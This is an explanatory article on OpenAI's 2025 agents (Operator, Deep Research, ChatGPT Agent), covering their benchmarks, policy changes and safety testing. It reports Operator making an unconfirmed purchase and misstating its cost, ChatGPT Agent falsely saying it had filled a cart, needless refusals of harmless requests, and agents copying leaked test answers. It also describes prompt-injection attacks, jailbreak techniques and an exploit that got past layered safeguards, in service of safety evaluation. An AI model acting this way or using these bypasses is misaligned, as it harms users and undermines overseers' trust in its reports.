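# OpenAI's agent launches of 2025: Operator, Deep Research and ChatGPT Agent

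## The three products and OpenAI's risk ratings

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released Operator, Deep Research and ChatGPT Agent between January and July 2025. Each is an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer). Operator works a web browser on the user's behalf. Deep Research reads many online sources and writes a report with citations. ChatGPT Agent does both. In Operator's launch video, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described agents as systems that "can do work for you independently". The blogger Simon Willison quoted this definition the same day in *Introducing Operator* (2025) and called the term "agent" notoriously vague.

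During the same months, OpenAI rewrote its policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. In January, the policy barred the release of any model that still scored High for risk after safeguards. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent while treating it as High in biology and chemistry.

### Operator

OpenAI released Operator on January 23, 2025 to US subscribers on ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan. A user types in a task, such as ordering groceries or filling in a form, and Operator carries it out in a browser that runs on OpenAI's servers. Willison noted that the screen closely resembled a demonstration that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had released in October 2024. But Anthropic's version required users to set up the software on their own machines, and he judged Operator "much more of a product".

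Operator runs on a model called the Computer-Using Agent (CUA), which combines the image-reading ability of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's general-purpose model, with reasoning that OpenAI trained separately. It needs no special connection to the websites it visits. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes how the model works in a loop. It receives a screenshot of the browser, reasons in writing about the next step based on the current and earlier screenshots and its past actions, and then clicks, scrolls or types. It repeats this with a new screenshot each time until it judges the task complete or needs the user. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent hands the browser over to the user for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, and should ask for the user's approval before a significant action, such as submitting an order.

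The *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report for the product, describes how the company trained the model in two stages. Supervised learning, partly on demonstrations by human trainers, taught the model to read a screen and click the right button. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that leads to good results, then taught it to correct errors and handle unexpected situations.

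CUA completed 38.1% of tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark that covers a whole operating system, compared with 22.0% for the best earlier system and 72.4% for people. On WebArena, which uses simulated online shops and forums, CUA reached 58.1%, compared with 78.2% for people. OpenAI also announced a record of 87% on WebVoyager, a set of mostly simple tasks on live sites, although its comparison lists an earlier browsing agent with the same score. The sample OSWorld prompt OpenAI published tells the model not to ask for permission, so the 38.1% score probably describes a less restricted agent than the one customers got.

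In repeated trials, Operator built a shopping list in the to-do app Todoist in all ten attempts, but found a suitable Seattle townhouse on the property site Redfin in only three of ten. It succeeded three times when asked to look for a London concert hall, and eight times when the prompt also spelled out the hours and told it to check the site's filters. A good part of its reliability therefore depended on the user already knowing the website.

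On March 11 OpenAI offered the same model to selected developers in its usage tiers 3 to 5. According to the forum announcement *New tools for building agents*, a developer's program sends in a screenshot and gets back an action to perform. VentureBeat reported a price of $3 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $12 per million output tokens. On May 23 OpenAI (2025) announced, in an addendum to the system card for its reasoning model o3, that it was moving Operator to a version of o3. Developers stayed on the GPT-4o version. The new Operator inherited o3's skill at writing code but had no terminal of its own to run it in.

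### Deep Research

OpenAI released Deep Research on February 2, ten days after Operator. Pro subscribers again got it first, with up to 100 queries a month, but access then widened much faster than Operator's had. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it reached Pro users in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area on February 5, subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan on February 25, and free users on April 24, with five queries a month on a lighter model. The user asks a question, waits five to thirty minutes, and receives a report with cited sources.

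The model is an early version of o3 that OpenAI tuned for browsing and data analysis. OpenAI built new sets of browsing tasks to train it to search, click, read files and run Python code in an isolated environment. Some tasks had a known answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric listing what a good response should contain. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) explains that a second model, which also reasoned step by step, graded each response against the answer or the rubric. The rubric is a softer check than a known answer because the grade depends on how the second model interprets it.

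At launch the model scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 had scored 9.1%. The comparison somewhat favors Deep Research, because it is the only model in OpenAI's list marked as having browsing and Python.

### Why OpenAI merged them

Someone who wanted to buy a commuter bike could ask Deep Research to read reviews and specifications across the web and return a cited comparison. OpenAI's own examples included a report on commuter bikes. But Deep Research could not use a shop's filters, see anything behind a login or place an order. Operator could open the shop, find the right size and proceed to the checkout, where the user would pay, but it was poor at the long analysis needed to choose a bike. The buyer had to transfer Deep Research's findings to Operator manually.

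OpenAI wrote in February that it meant to combine Operator and Deep Research, and users' behavior gave it another reason to do so. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), published on July 17, reported that many of the requests people brought to Operator were better suited to Deep Research.

ChatGPT Agent gives one model a virtual computer with a visual browser like Operator's, a text browser for reading long pages quickly, and a terminal for running code and handling files. Connectors link it to the user's accounts in services such as Gmail and GitHub. For the bike, the agent could read reviews in the text browser, work out the running costs in the terminal, find a free day for delivery in the user's calendar, and then use the visual browser for the shop. It would stop for the user to log in and again to confirm the purchase. The tools share the same virtual computer, so a file downloaded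 with one is available to the others. The user can interrupt at any time and change the task without losing the work so far.

ChatGPT Agent's broad access makes it convenient, but also exposes a single agent to both private accounts and untrusted web pages. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that the overall risk was higher than Operator's.

Pro subscribers got access that day, with a limit of 400 messages a month. Plus and Team subscribers got access over the next few days, with a limit of 40 a month. Enterprise and Edu customers got access on August 8, according to the release notes in OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025). The agent was not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

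At launch, ChatGPT Agent scored well above Deep Research. On BrowseComp, OpenAI's own test of finding obscure information on the web, it reached 68.9%, 17.4 percentage points higher. On Humanity's Last Exam it scored 41.6%, or 44.4% when it made up to eight attempts and submitted the one with the highest self-reported confidence. An agent with a browser can sometimes find a test's answers online, so OpenAI blocked the sites where it had seen this happen, had another model check every attempt for signs of copying, and counted suspicious attempts as wrong.

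The 27.4% score on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished research-level mathematics problems, calls for more caution. OpenAI had exclusive access to 237 of the 290 private questions in the tiers it used. It also compared an agent that had a browser and a terminal with older models that had only Python scripts and a smaller token budget. The research group Epoch AI did the grading, which makes the score more credible, but the agent's lead over the older models reflects its extra tools and larger token budget as well as a better model.

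All of these scores are now out of date. By July 2026 OpenAI was selling an agent that could work on a single project for hours, and that September it introduced GPT-6 Astra, which improved further on research and computer use.

### What became of the products

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it announced that the separate Operator site would close within weeks, and the site is no longer accessible. ChatGPT Agent lasted roughly a year longer. Stephanie Palazzolo and Sri Muppidi of The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the effort, reported that the product peaked around its launch at four million paying users a week, about 11% of ChatGPT's paying users. Within months the number had dropped below one million. OpenAI had hoped that 10% of ChatGPT's 680 million weekly users would use the agent, but most were on the free plan, which did not include it. The company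 also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

The same person attributed this to people not quite knowing what to do with a general-purpose browsing agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* also cites slowness, unreliability and security problems, and describes a turn toward specialized agents, such as one for shopping research.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, the replacement for ChatGPT agent, on July 9, 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) presents it as an agent that works across a user's apps and files and produces finished documents, spreadsheets and websites. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, now directs people to ChatGPT Work and describes the older agent as "no longer available". OpenAI has also marked the 2025 launch post as outdated.

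The handover was rough for subscribers, who complained in the forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)* that agent mode had vanished without explanation and that Work could open LinkedIn but had to stop at the login. The login restriction was a step back, because the design had let users take over for logins since Operator. On August 25, 2026, OpenAI restored the ability to act on some signed-in sites for Plus and Pro subscribers, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes*.

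Of the three products, Deep Research has lasted best. OpenAI still offers it and runs it on its latest models by default. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users can edit the research plan beforehand and restrict the search to chosen sites. It has also been available inside ChatGPT Work since September 9, 2026.

### The Preparedness Framework before and after April 2025

OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities is the Preparedness Framework. The version in force when Operator and Deep Research came out had four risk categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to copy itself, improve itself or acquire resources. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's safety leaders, reviewed test results and rated the risk in each category as Low, Medium, High or Critical. OpenAI could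 deploy a model only if it scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place. It could continue developing a model only if it scored High or below.

Operator met that standard, with ratings of Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else. OpenAI carried over the persuasion and cybersecurity ratings from GPT-4o and ran new tests only where control of a browser might matter. Operator succeeded 1% of the time on a set of tasks that involved using biological design tools or ordering DNA online. It reached the page with the genome of an Ebola strain in all ten attempts but never copied the first 60 letters correctly. In the autonomy tests, it did well at renting computing power through a website but made mistakes with code and long passwords, again because it read them visually from the screen.

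That makes the Low ratings somewhat fragile, because they depended a good deal on a clumsy interface. Six months later, ChatGPT Agent got a terminal, which lets a model copy a string exactly.

OpenAI revised the framework on April 15, 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new relative to what already exists, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI moved long-range autonomy, self-replication, and nuclear and radiological threats to a list of research categories, for which it is still developing tests. It removed persuasion from the framework and now handles it through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

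OpenAI replaced the four levels with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model's capability is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. In biology and chemistry, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. In self-improvement, it means that a model would be worth as much as a capable mid-career assistant for every OpenAI researcher, according to a table in the online edition of the Deep Research system card, which uses the new categories.

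OpenAI may now release a model rated High if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a model rated Critical, it also requires such safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision.

The old score already took safeguards into account, so a model with dangerous abilities but strong protections could in principle have been rated Medium. The change is therefore not simply a loosening. The new version considers abilities and safeguards separately, which is clearer because a company can admit that a model is dangerous without thereby forbidding its release. But the decision to release then depends on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approved of the general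 direction of the safeguards against misuse but called the High standard "super vague", since it doesn't specify how much assurance is enough.

Fortune (2025) reported two other complaints from critics. One was that dropping persuasion turned a mandatory test for disinformation into a voluntary one. The other was about a clause under which OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself would decide whether the first and last of these conditions were met.

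OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent three months later. The company had no definitive evidence that the model crossed the High threshold in biology, but treated it as though it did and launched it with the corresponding safeguards. Under the January rules, OpenAI could not have released the model if it still scored High after mitigation.

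## Safeguards against mistakes and malicious web pages, and what users found

An agent that can send email and place orders can do damage that a chatbot can't. OpenAI's Operator system card lists three sources of risk: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a mistake, and a website that tries to take control of the agent. To reduce these risks, Operator refuses some tasks and asks for the user's approval before significant actions, a step OpenAI calls a confirmation. On sensitive sites, "watch mode" pauses the agent when the user stops watching. A separate monitor looks for hostile instructions on the screen.

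OpenAI developed these layers with the help of red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. Its own staff first tested a model with no safeguards, under orders to step in before it did any real damage. Vetted outside testers in twenty countries, who together were fluent in two dozen languages, then attacked a version with initial protections. OpenAI named 48 of them in the card, along with two organizations, ScaleAI and Lysios LLC. Because Operator was connected to the live internet, the testers avoided tasks that could hurt anyone and sometimes built mock websites and inboxes instead. OpenAI cautioned that they might therefore have missed the worst cases.

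### Refusals

In OpenAI's tests, Operator refused 97% of illicit tasks and every search for sensitive personal data. OpenAI also blocked websites that could enable prohibited activity and trained the model to decline some legal tasks where an error would be costly, such as bank transactions and stock trades. On a synthetic test, Operator refused 94% of these high-risk tasks.

Operator also refused many requests it should have carried out. On a test for needless refusals that OpenAI had built for ordinary chat, it handled only 55% of harmless requests properly, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had deliberately made the first release especially cautious.

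OpenAI reported that the o3 version that replaced it in May did better on both measures, refusing every illicit task in the test and reducing needless refusals on a separate set of tasks from 30% to 13%. The older model was therefore probably refusing some requests because it couldn't tell harmless ones from harmful ones.

One comparison in the May addendum overstates the new model's improvement, though. On StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI listed 0.97 for the o3 Operator and 0.37 for the original. OpenAI seems to have copied the wrong number, because in January it reported 0.66 for the original Operator and 0.37 for GPT-4o. The January scores also used a harsher measure, which counts only the most effective jailbreaks.

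### Mistakes, confirmations and watch mode

OpenAI tested Operator without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from customers, such as purchases and email management. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of the wrong email labels, a reminder to take medication on the wrong date, and the wrong item in a food order. With only 100 tasks tested, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be anywhere between about 2% and 11%.

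Confirmations were the main safeguard against mistakes. On 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, the finished model asked for approval in 92% of the cases that called for it. OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%, which would reduce serious errors from five per hundred tasks to one per two hundred.

OpenAI didn't explain how it arrived at that estimate. The estimate is close to the recall figure, so it probably assumes that users spot the error whenever the agent asks for confirmation. That assumption is optimistic, because a user could confirm the medication reminder without noticing the wrong date.

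Sometimes the agent didn't ask at all. The columnist Geoffrey Fowler described such a case in his February 2025 Washington Post column, *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life*. He asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, and logged in to his grocery accounts so that it could search them. It found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs there to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer.

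A few minutes later, Fowler got an alert from his credit card app about a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, which came to $31.43 with the tip and fees. It reported the purchase afterwards and gave the wrong total, $19.68. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards, and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and making the requirements stricter.

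Besides the missing confirmation, a second safeguard didn't apply. Operator was supposed to hand over the browser for the user to enter payment details, but Instacart already had Fowler's card on file. Fowler hadn't thought about this when he logged in. Anyone who gives an agent access to a shopping account may also be giving it a way to pay.

OpenAI's later tests show improvement in this area. The o3 Operator asked for confirmation in 94% of cases overall and before every financial transaction in the test set. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), ChatGPT Agent asked before every financial transaction and every change to document permissions, and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. Its overall rate was 91%, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many correct responses as failures. OpenAI also manually tested the agent on eight tasks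 where it might easily have revealed private data by mistake, and it passed all eight.

Watch mode covers sites where a mistake could be especially serious. On an email site, for instance, Operator pauses if the user becomes inactive or leaves the page, and resumes when the user returns. ChatGPT Agent kept the feature for email and bank accounts and left it on for the rest of the task. The precaution is sensible, but having to sit and watch removes much of the reason for using an agent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it made Operator "a lot less useful" for these tasks, and wondered how tempted people would be to bypass it with a second computer.

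### Hostile web pages

A prompt injection is an instruction planted in a web page, email or file to make an agent act against its user's wishes. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks Operator to check email, and the inbox contains a message telling Operator to fill in a survey. The protected model reports the message and asks whether to proceed.

OpenAI tested Operator on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. With no protection, the model fell for 62% of them. Written instructions to be careful reduced this to 47%, and the final model, with further training, fell for 23%, or about seven scenarios. OpenAI reviewed these by hand and judged only one to be truly concerning, which the monitor caught. The o3 version of Operator fell for 20%, so switching to a stronger model helped only slightly.

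The monitor was therefore the main defense. It checks the screen during a task and pauses Operator when it detects a possible attack. On 77 attempts from red-teaming sessions, it had a recall of 99%, missing one borderline case that had failed against Operator anyway. OpenAI also disclosed that after one session turned up new attacks, it raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. This shows that OpenAI can update the monitor quickly, but it also suggests that the 99% figure applies to attacks OpenAI already knew about, and that the first victims of a new kind of attack may get considerably less protection.

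False alarms are the other difficulty. The monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, or about one in 300. Attacks are presumably much rarer than that. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the monitor would almost certainly catch it, but it would also stop on about 34 harmless screens, so only about 3% of its alarms would be real. OpenAI's reported precision of 90% (the share of alarms that are correct) comes from the red-teaming set, where attacks were common.

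The user can dismiss a false alarm with one click. The weak point is that the user must decide whether the screen is safe, and someone who has dismissed thirty mistaken warnings may well dismiss the real one. Willison posted an example of a false alarm from the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who had asked Operator to make a meme. The monitor stopped the task because the caption read "I can assist with any user request".

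On launch day, Willison doubted that the defenses would work and expected "all kinds of novel successful" attacks once people began exploring the product. He advised users to start a fresh session for each task so that a malicious page could not reach accounts still logged in from an earlier task. OpenAI called resisting such attacks an open research problem.

The risk grew when OpenAI gave developers access to the model in March. Developers could run it outside a browser, where a successful prompt injection might reach the computer's operating system. They could also change the system message, the standing instructions that help keep the model within its rules. OpenAI kept the checks for injections and sensitive sites, supplied a ready-made isolated environment, and recommended human oversight.

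Deep Research carried less risk because it could read the web but couldn't log in or buy anything. An attacker might still make it give a false answer or leak something the user had typed. OpenAI tested five kinds of attack on its answers, such as planted text telling it to recommend a particular website. Before OpenAI added its protections, these attacks succeeded in 1.5% to 4% of attempts with text alone and in 5% to 19% when images were involved. Afterwards, eight of the ten rates were zero and the highest was 2.63%, or one success in 38 attempts. The image tests had only 32 to 39 attempts each, so a true success rate of up to about 8% could still produce a score of zero.

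None of those tests measured data theft. To prevent it, OpenAI relied on a rule that Deep Research may not visit web addresses it has constructed itself. Otherwise an attacker could have it open an address containing the user's password or access key, then read the secret from the website's records. The rule has a big advantage over training because it blocks this kind of leak even when the model has fallen for the attack.

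### ChatGPT Agent's wider exposure

ChatGPT Agent made the problem harder because it could both act on websites and reach the user's files and email. OpenAI compared ChatGPT Agent with both versions of Operator.

| Share of test cases handled correctly | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Not leaking data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
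| Not fetching private data and leaking it | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

The new agent was better at ignoring irrelevant instructions but worse than the o3 Operator at resisting data theft. The third row is the most worrying because it covers attacks in which the agent must retrieve the private information itself, and ChatGPT Agent had more places to get it from. It failed a third of these cases. It was also more likely than either version of Operator to carry out tasks it was supposed to refuse, such as account transfers.

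OpenAI based the injection scenarios on attacks found in red teaming, and it tested the model without the monitors and other protections around it. Users would therefore have lost data to fewer than one malicious page in three. The model resisted 99.5% of synthetic attacks in the text browser. OpenAI published no comparable figures for the whole system, so the tests show how many attacks the other protections had to stop, but not how many they stopped.

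OpenAI added two restrictions at launch that did not depend on the model's judgment. It turned off ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about the user from earlier conversations, so attackers could not extract them. It also limited the terminal's internet access to downloading images and certain datasets, such as official government statistics. Both restrictions made the agent less capable, and OpenAI said it might revisit them. Several cybersecurity firms tested the agent's resistance to injections before launch, but OpenAI did not publish the details, to avoid helping attackers.

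The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI systems, had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later tested the released product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user was logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but it then got past those protections with an exploit that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

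The quick repair is a good sign for the arrangement with CAISI. But OpenAI and several outside firms had tested the product before its release, and the exploit still defeated several layers of protection together in the released version. Layers reduce risk most when they fail independently. CAISI's result is a reason to doubt that they always do, and to rely more on tests of the complete product than on separate scores for each part.

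### How useful people found the agents

Most early reviewers of Operator found it impressive to watch but slow to use. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) pointed out that every task in OpenAI's demonstration was already easy without an agent, and that supervising Operator used up much of the time it saved. A Bloomberg reporter quoted by Futurism found that it needed a "lot of adult supervision".

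Users quoted by Mowshowitz reported that Operator missed buttons by a few pixels and failed to book an Amtrak train, though some admitted that they rarely managed to book one on the first try either. One user got it to handle a bill from a photograph, leaving only the card details to enter. For Fowler, Operator booked a restaurant and changed a Facebook privacy setting, but got a calendar date wrong. When he asked it for a cheaper internet plan, it misread a $13 saving as a price of $13 a month. When he pressed it for the full cost, it found in the fine print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

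In *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) described giving Operator an image of a shopping list with 16 items to buy. Operator read five bananas as fifteen and, even after corrections, put only 13 of the items in the cart. A second attempt took more than 30 minutes and several interventions. Lee ordered the same groceries by hand in under four minutes.

When Lee repeated the test with ChatGPT Agent in July, it found 15 of the 16 items and missed only the onions. The grocery chain Harris Teeter uses the login page of its parent company, Kroger, and a monitor that checked for actions the user hadn't requested blocked the page because Lee had never mentioned Kroger. He got past it by asking to log in. A similar block interrupted him when he asked the agent to buy a light bulb on Amazon. The check is reasonable, but in both cases the monitor blocked steps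 that were part of his request.

Other reviewers' experience with ChatGPT Agent depended heavily on the task. A reviewer for Android Authority watched it fill a cart with pizza ingredients within four minutes, skipping items it considered overpriced, before it handed over the browser for login and payment. In The Verge's test, the agent spent 50 minutes looking for lamps on Etsy, then said it had put five in the reporter's cart. The cart was empty, probably because the agent had been using its own browser without the reporter's login. It refused to set up a bank transfer, as OpenAI intended. It also offered to order flowers, then said it couldn't place orders at all.

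Isa Fulford, OpenAI's research lead for the product, responded to complaints about speed by telling The Verge that users can start a task in the background and come back later instead of watching it. This works best for long, dull reading jobs where mistakes do little harm. In MacStories' *Some Early Tests and Notes on ChatGPT Agent*, the agent spent an uninterrupted hour searching 33 issues of a newsletter for one writer's articles. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Agent handles my most annoying tasks* gave it ten out of ten for planning meals and building a grocery list. Working in the background is less suited to shopping and email, where the user has to keep coming back for confirmations and watch mode.

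Lee doubted that better reliability would solve this. Users would have to tell an agent which brand of peanut butter they prefer, for example, and he expected most people to find it easier to choose products themselves than to write down all their preferences. Mowshowitz was more hopeful in January. He compared the agent to a hired shopper, whose work a customer checks closely at first and less as trust grows. He also endorsed the economist Tyler Cowen's prediction that within a year "many of us" would be using an updated version for many ordinary tasks.

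The steep fall in ChatGPT Agent's use after its launch supports Lee's view, at least for 2025. The Decoder suggested that the name also hurt the product, because it didn't distinguish this agent from the others already in ChatGPT. Demand for agents in general has since recovered. The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) reported a combined 10 million weekly users for ChatGPT Work and the coding assistant Codex in July 2026. That figure comes from OpenAI and includes programmers, so it doesn't show how many people now let an agent do their shopping.

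## Deep Research: accuracy, risk tests and a late safety report

OpenAI released Deep Research to subscribers on its $200 Pro plan on February 2, 2025, but didn't publish the system card until February 25. For those three weeks, subscribers were using a version of o3, then OpenAI's most powerful reasoning model. OpenAI had not yet released o3 itself or published any safety results for it.

### The dispute over timing

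Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *We're in Deep Research* that OpenAI had published a system card for the smaller model o3-mini two days before it launched Deep Research without one. He thought this launch went "strongly against the spirit" of voluntary commitments OpenAI had made to the White House in 2023 and at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. He read those commitments as requiring safety information for all significant new public releases.

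Miles Brundage, whom Mowshowitz quoted, was sad to see no system card "or even any brief discussion of red teaming". OpenAI had promised "even more rigorous testing" in the coming weeks. Brundage couldn't tell whether any red teaming had happened yet, or whether OpenAI would withdraw the product if a later test produced a High score. He supported gradual release, but said that didn't mean "anything goes as long as it's 200/month".

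OpenAI sent Mowshowitz a formal reply and added the same statement to its launch post on February 3. The company said it had tested the early version of o3 rigorously, rated it Medium risk, and would publish a system card when Plus subscribers got access. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI believed it had to publish safety information when it released a product to Plus users, free users or developers, but not when it released one only to Pro users. He disagreed, since anyone could pay the $200 for Pro and heavy users could open several accounts. He conceded that such a slow product with a monthly cap might be mostly harmless, but he worried more about how OpenAI would behave when the stakes and the competitive pressure were higher.

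Saahil Gupta started a Change.org petition, *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*, which also called for a separate risk assessment for each subscription plan. It drew 15 supporters. Change.org labels the petition a victory, but OpenAI published the card on the schedule it had already announced.

OpenAI says in the card that it completed safety tests, capability evaluations and governance reviews before the Pro launch, then used the time before the wider release for "further human probing and automated testing for select risks". It doesn't date the individual tests, so readers can't tell which results OpenAI had on February 2. The card supports OpenAI's claim that it followed its own rules, which allowed the release of a model rated Medium. It doesn't settle whether Pro users and outside researchers should have had the results from the start. They had good reason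 to want the card sooner, because it included a warning about biological threats.

The card lists 33 individual red teamers and one organization, Lysios LLC, as outside testers of the model. They looked for leaks of personal information, prohibited content and dangerous advice, and got past some refusals with role-play, euphemisms, Morse code and deliberate misspellings. One tester used Deep Research to find the social media channels of a group known for promoting violence. In a comparison of answers to requests for risky advice, such as how to plan an attack, testers judged Deep Research safer than GPT-4o 59% of the time, but safer than o3-mini only 45% of the time.

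### Accuracy and privacy

On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, Deep Research had an accuracy of 0.86 and a hallucination rate of 0.13, compared with 0.55 and 0.20 for o1. OpenAI thinks Deep Research's true hallucination rate is lower than 0.13, because some of the test's answers were out of date. For example, the model might correctly list more of a celebrity's children than the answer key did.

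The two figures for Deep Research add up to 0.99, which suggests that it attempted nearly every question, while o1 left about a quarter unanswered. Of the questions they attempted, Deep Research got about 13% wrong and o1 about 27%. This is a clear improvement, but it is weaker evidence about long reports on open-ended questions, because looking up a fact about a named person is one of the easier jobs for a model that can search the web.

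Another test suggests that the model tended to guess when it lacked the information to answer. BBQ, a test for social stereotypes, includes ambiguous questions whose correct answer is "unknown". Deep Research got 63% of these right, compared with 96% for o1 and 97% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had acknowledged at launch that the model often failed to convey uncertainty and could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumor.

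Deep Research posed a privacy risk because it could gather scattered facts about a private person into a detailed profile. OpenAI added a blocklist and trained the model to refuse requests for sensitive information, such as a home address, even when the information was online. On 55 handwritten test prompts, the model followed the personal-data rules 96% of the time, compared with 69% for a version without the safeguards. On 200 synthetic prompts, the rates were 98% and 78%.

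### How browsing contaminated the hacking tests

OpenAI tested the model's hacking ability on more than 100 published challenges from "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text, the flag. The model worked on a Linux machine with standard hacking tools. Given twelve attempts at each challenge, it solved 55% of the collegiate ones without browsing and 91% with browsing. Taken at face value, these results show that web access made the model much better at hacking.

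But players often publish their solutions after a contest. OpenAI found many runs in which the model had searched the web, come across such a solution, and taken a crucial step or even the flag from it. These runs counted as successes even though the model had not done all the hacking itself. This contamination inflates the score because a new target in the real world has no published solution. OpenAI removed the runs in which the model had found hints or solutions and recalculated the average success rate for a single attempt.

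| Level of challenge | All runs with browsing | Without contaminated runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| Collegiate | 56.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

After this correction, the difference between the model's results with and without browsing was within the margin of error. OpenAI concluded that most of the apparent benefit of browsing had come from contamination. The correction is rough, because the model might have solved some of the discarded challenges unaided, and because it isn't always clear whether a partial write-up or source code revealed the answer.

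The problem extends beyond hacking. Developers used to guard against contamination mainly by keeping test questions out of a model's training data, but an agent that can search during the test may still find the answers. OpenAI had already faced this at launch with GAIA, a public benchmark of real-world questions. The answers had leaked so widely that the company blocked several websites before reporting a record score of 67.4%. Blocking helps only with leaks the tester knows about. Unpublished questions are safer, but outsiders can't easily check their quality.

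### Four Medium ratings

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group rated Deep Research Medium in all four risk categories.

Deep Research was the first OpenAI model rated above Low for cybersecurity risk. Even without browsing, it scored nearly three times as high as o1 on the collegiate challenges. It stayed below the High threshold even when OpenAI counted the contaminated runs. The company argued that contests are much easier than real attacks, because players know a weakness exists and get a hint about where to start, while real attackers have to combine several weaknesses and avoid detection. To prepare for models that might reach High, OpenAI planned to add more challenges and build a realistic simulated network for testing complete attacks.

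The persuasion rating reflected the model's arguments, which ranked in the 80th to 90th percentile of human replies on a Reddit debate forum. OpenAI thought Deep Research was too slow and expensive for mass persuasion campaigns. The model autonomy rating was based mainly on its skill at well-specified programming tasks. It solved 68% of the real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, but earned at least a bronze medal in only 11% of a set of machine-learning competitions. OpenAI took its weak results on research tasks as a sign that it could not yet do the open-ended work needed to improve AI systems.

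OpenAI rated Deep Research Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats because it found that the tool could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It also warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices do so, which would warrant a High rating, and expected them to reach that threshold "in the near future".

The test results were mixed. A version without safety training answered 62% of 350 virology troubleshooting questions correctly, well above the average human score. On a harder test of fixing flawed laboratory protocols, the released model scored 28% at best, below the 42% median for scientists with PhDs. Biosecurity experts from Signature Science, a scientific consultancy, tried to get the version without safety training to design new threats. They found it meaningfully better than o1 at connecting ideas from different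 parts of biology, but none of its answers was both novel and technically feasible. Other experts judged that it would not fully enable an average novice to create a biological threat.

The released model reliably refused OpenAI's long-form questions about making biological weapons. OpenAI found no meaningful ability to help with nuclear or radiological weapons, although it tested this without access to classified information. The Medium rating was defensible on this evidence, but OpenAI expected it to be short-lived, and five months later the company treated ChatGPT Agent as High.

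### How users and outside researchers judged the reports

Many early users were enthusiastic. Willison called Deep Research the best tool of its kind he had tried. Mowshowitz quoted Siqi Chen, who found it more valuable than the private team he was paying $150,000 to research treatments for his daughter's brain tumor.

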